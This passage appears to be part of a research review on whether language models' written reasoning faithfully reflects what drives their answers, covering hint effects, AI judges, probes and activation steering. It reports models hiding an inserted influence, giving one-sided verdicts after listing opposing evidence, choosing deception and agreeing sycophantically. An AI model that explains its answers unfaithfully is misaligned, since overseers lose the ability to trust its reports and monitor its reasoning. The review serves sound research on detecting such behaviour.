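Editing the reasoning can also reveal where an influence enters. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model from different points in its reasoning to see whether a hint acts early, acts late or accumulates. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) adds to the model's thinking a reason to leave out an expected name, such as a claim that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. It reports that such insertions shape the response but that models don't disclose them. Reasoning can therefore determine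 an answer even when the model later explains that answer incorrectly.

### Reasoning that carries the correction

In some cases the written reasoning reduces a bias. When Zaman and Srivastava put the hint in the question's metadata, the reasoning Qwen3-32B wrote after seeing it made the hinted answer less likely on both sets of questions they tried, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

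*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found a similar benefit in choices between honesty and deception. Models from several families chose the honest option more often when they had to reason before answering. But their reasoning often read like a balanced overview of both options, and a decision to deceive could follow it, so a reader could not reliably predict individual decisions from the reasoning.

More reasoning gives a model a chance to find an error, but it doesn't always help. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with thinking switched on and off as they decided how far to trust a source. In both modes, the models trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones.

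### Evidence on both sides and a one-sided verdict

A judge can also write down the evidence it needs and then give a verdict that doesn't reflect it, much as Claude's self-critique identified fabricated citations but passed the verdicts that relied on them. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four judges on 150 factual claims whose evidence was labelled as conflicting in a dataset. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

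A short prompt only named these four verdicts and briefly explained them. A detailed prompt listed the conditions for "conflicting", gave three examples and told judges not to treat a mixed case as a refutation. In a third condition, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then received the detailed prompt along with its list. The table shows how often each judge gave a one-sided verdict on the conflicting claims. The last column counts the one-sided verdicts a judge gave after listing evidence for the other side.

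| Judge | Brief prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and own list | Opposing evidence on its list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.4% | 30.0% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.1% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.3% | 21.3% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

The detailed instructions changed the verdicts as well as the explanations. They more than halved the number of one-sided verdicts from three judges and cut those from gpt-oss-120b by about a quarter. Their effect on false "conflicting" verdicts, where the evidence was actually one-sided, is unclear because Xu states in one place that the brief prompt led to fewer of them and in another that the detailed prompt did. Listing the evidence helped three of the judges further. For GPT-5.6 Terra, however, it removed 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 false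 "conflicting" ones, so much of the improvement came from using that label more freely.

The last column comes closest to measuring a change in the explanation alone. In about half of the remaining one-sided verdicts, the judge had just listed evidence for the other side, typically two items. A reader who saw this balanced list might reasonably assume that the judge had considered both sides in reaching its verdict.

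Xu also asked each judge, in a new conversation and without mentioning verdicts, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict under the detailed prompt, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. For claims on which they had correctly given a one-sided verdict, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The question wasn't a reliable test for the other two judges, which often failed to recognise conflicts they had themselves reported. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could evidently recognise the conflict when asked, but because the question directs attention to it, their answers don't show that they had recognised it when they gave their verdicts.

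Not every one-sided verdict here is a mistake, because a judge can list a weak objection and reasonably decide that it doesn't matter. The dataset's labels are also uncertain. When two reviewers checked the same 20 claims, one thought three should count as conflicting and the other thought two should, but they didn't pick any of the same claims.

### Reading and altering internal activity

The most obvious internal measurement is how much probability the model gives to other verdicts as it writes its own. Xu tried this with gpt-oss-120b. In all 57 cases where the model gave a one-sided verdict on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely next words. The model may still have considered "conflicting" earlier, because it had to write its reasoning first and the verdict only repeated the conclusion written there.

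A probe can look earlier. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained probes on the activations at the end of a misleading hint to detect whether the hint had made the hinted answer much more likely. Another model judged whether the written reasoning revealed that the answer relied on the hint. The figures are percentages of answers:

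| Hint used, according to the probe | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10.8 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Yes | No | 27.0 | 10.1 | 29.9 |
| No | Yes | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| No | No | 57.6 | 77.2 | 59.1 |

When the probe detected that a model had used the hint, the model acknowledged using it only 23% to 29% of the time. Qwen3-8B claimed to rely on the hint more often when the probe found no influence (9.0%) than when it found some (3.7%). An acknowledgement therefore doesn't prove influence either, although some of these cases may be probe errors, since the probes were right 83% to 91% of the time across the study's tasks.

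Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their written reasoning agree with the probe. Agreement improved, so the models reported the hint's influence more accurately, but that influence stayed about the same. In the cases where agreement had improved, removing the hint changed the output 59.5% of the time before training and 62.7% after. The same training did change how the models multiplied two-digit numbers. In the cases where agreement had improved, altering the intermediate results that a model had written down changed the output only 29% of the time before training, which suggests that the model often recalled the product instead of following its own working. After training, the figure was 72%.

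Finding a cue in the activations doesn't prove that it drove the answer. A model has to represent an applicant's race to follow an instruction to ignore it, so a probe that detects race may only confirm that the model read the prompt. Models also sometimes fail to act on what they represent, as when sycophantic models agree with a claim they represent as false. A probe can also detect something that only accompanies the influence. For example, models may follow hints more often on questions they find hard, so a probe for hint use could partly be detecting difficulty.

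This problem affects the evidence that moral self-correction is superficial. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?*, studied a version of Mistral 7B without safety training. An instruction to complete sentences with non-toxic content, repeated over five rounds, cut the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.070 to 0.036. Critical feedback from another model cut it to 0.023 and left less trace of toxicity in the activations than the instruction did. An earlier study they cite found that such instructions improve the output without clearly reducing the immorality represented inside the model. But the instruction mentions toxicity, so a probe could detect the topic of the prompt instead of a persistent tendency to write toxic text.

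Their behavioural test avoids that difficulty. They showed the model pairs of its own responses from different rounds and asked which was less toxic. For four of the six correction methods, its accuracy was lower than its success rate at making the text less toxic. It could apparently improve an answer without reliably recognising the improvement. This is what one would expect if the instruction sometimes changes only the answer, but the result comes from one small and now old model.

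Altering the activations is a better test of causation. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven biases, including those caused by a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument and a fake earlier answer. For each bias, the researchers used average-difference steering to push the model away from following the cue while it answered new questions.

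The table shows the share of errors caused by the cue that the edit corrected, and the share of correct answers that stayed correct after it. If the edit corrects a share *r* of the errors and makes a share *s* of the correct answers wrong, it raises accuracy only when the cue misleads the model on more than s/(r + s) of the questions the model would otherwise get right. The last column gives that threshold.

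| Model | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Edit helps if the cue misleads on more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 33% |

A random change of the same strength corrected fewer than 5% of the errors, so the directions that Gupta and colleagues found do affect the answers. But at least four-fifths of the errors remained after their edit. On clean cases, the models kept 94% to 98% of their correct answers after the edit, compared with 99% after the random change. Karvonen and Marks had more success with race and gender, and their edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by under 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

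Similar biases can also have different internal causes. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both pull a model towards a particular option. But the directions for the two biases had little in common in most models, and in Llama they were partly opposed. An internal test for one bias could therefore miss a closely related one.

Gupta and colleagues required single-letter answers with no written reasoning. In a pilot with reasoning, the direction for each bias was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one they had found without reasoning. Their method therefore can't yet show whether a bias persists when a model writes in its explanation that it has disregarded the cue.
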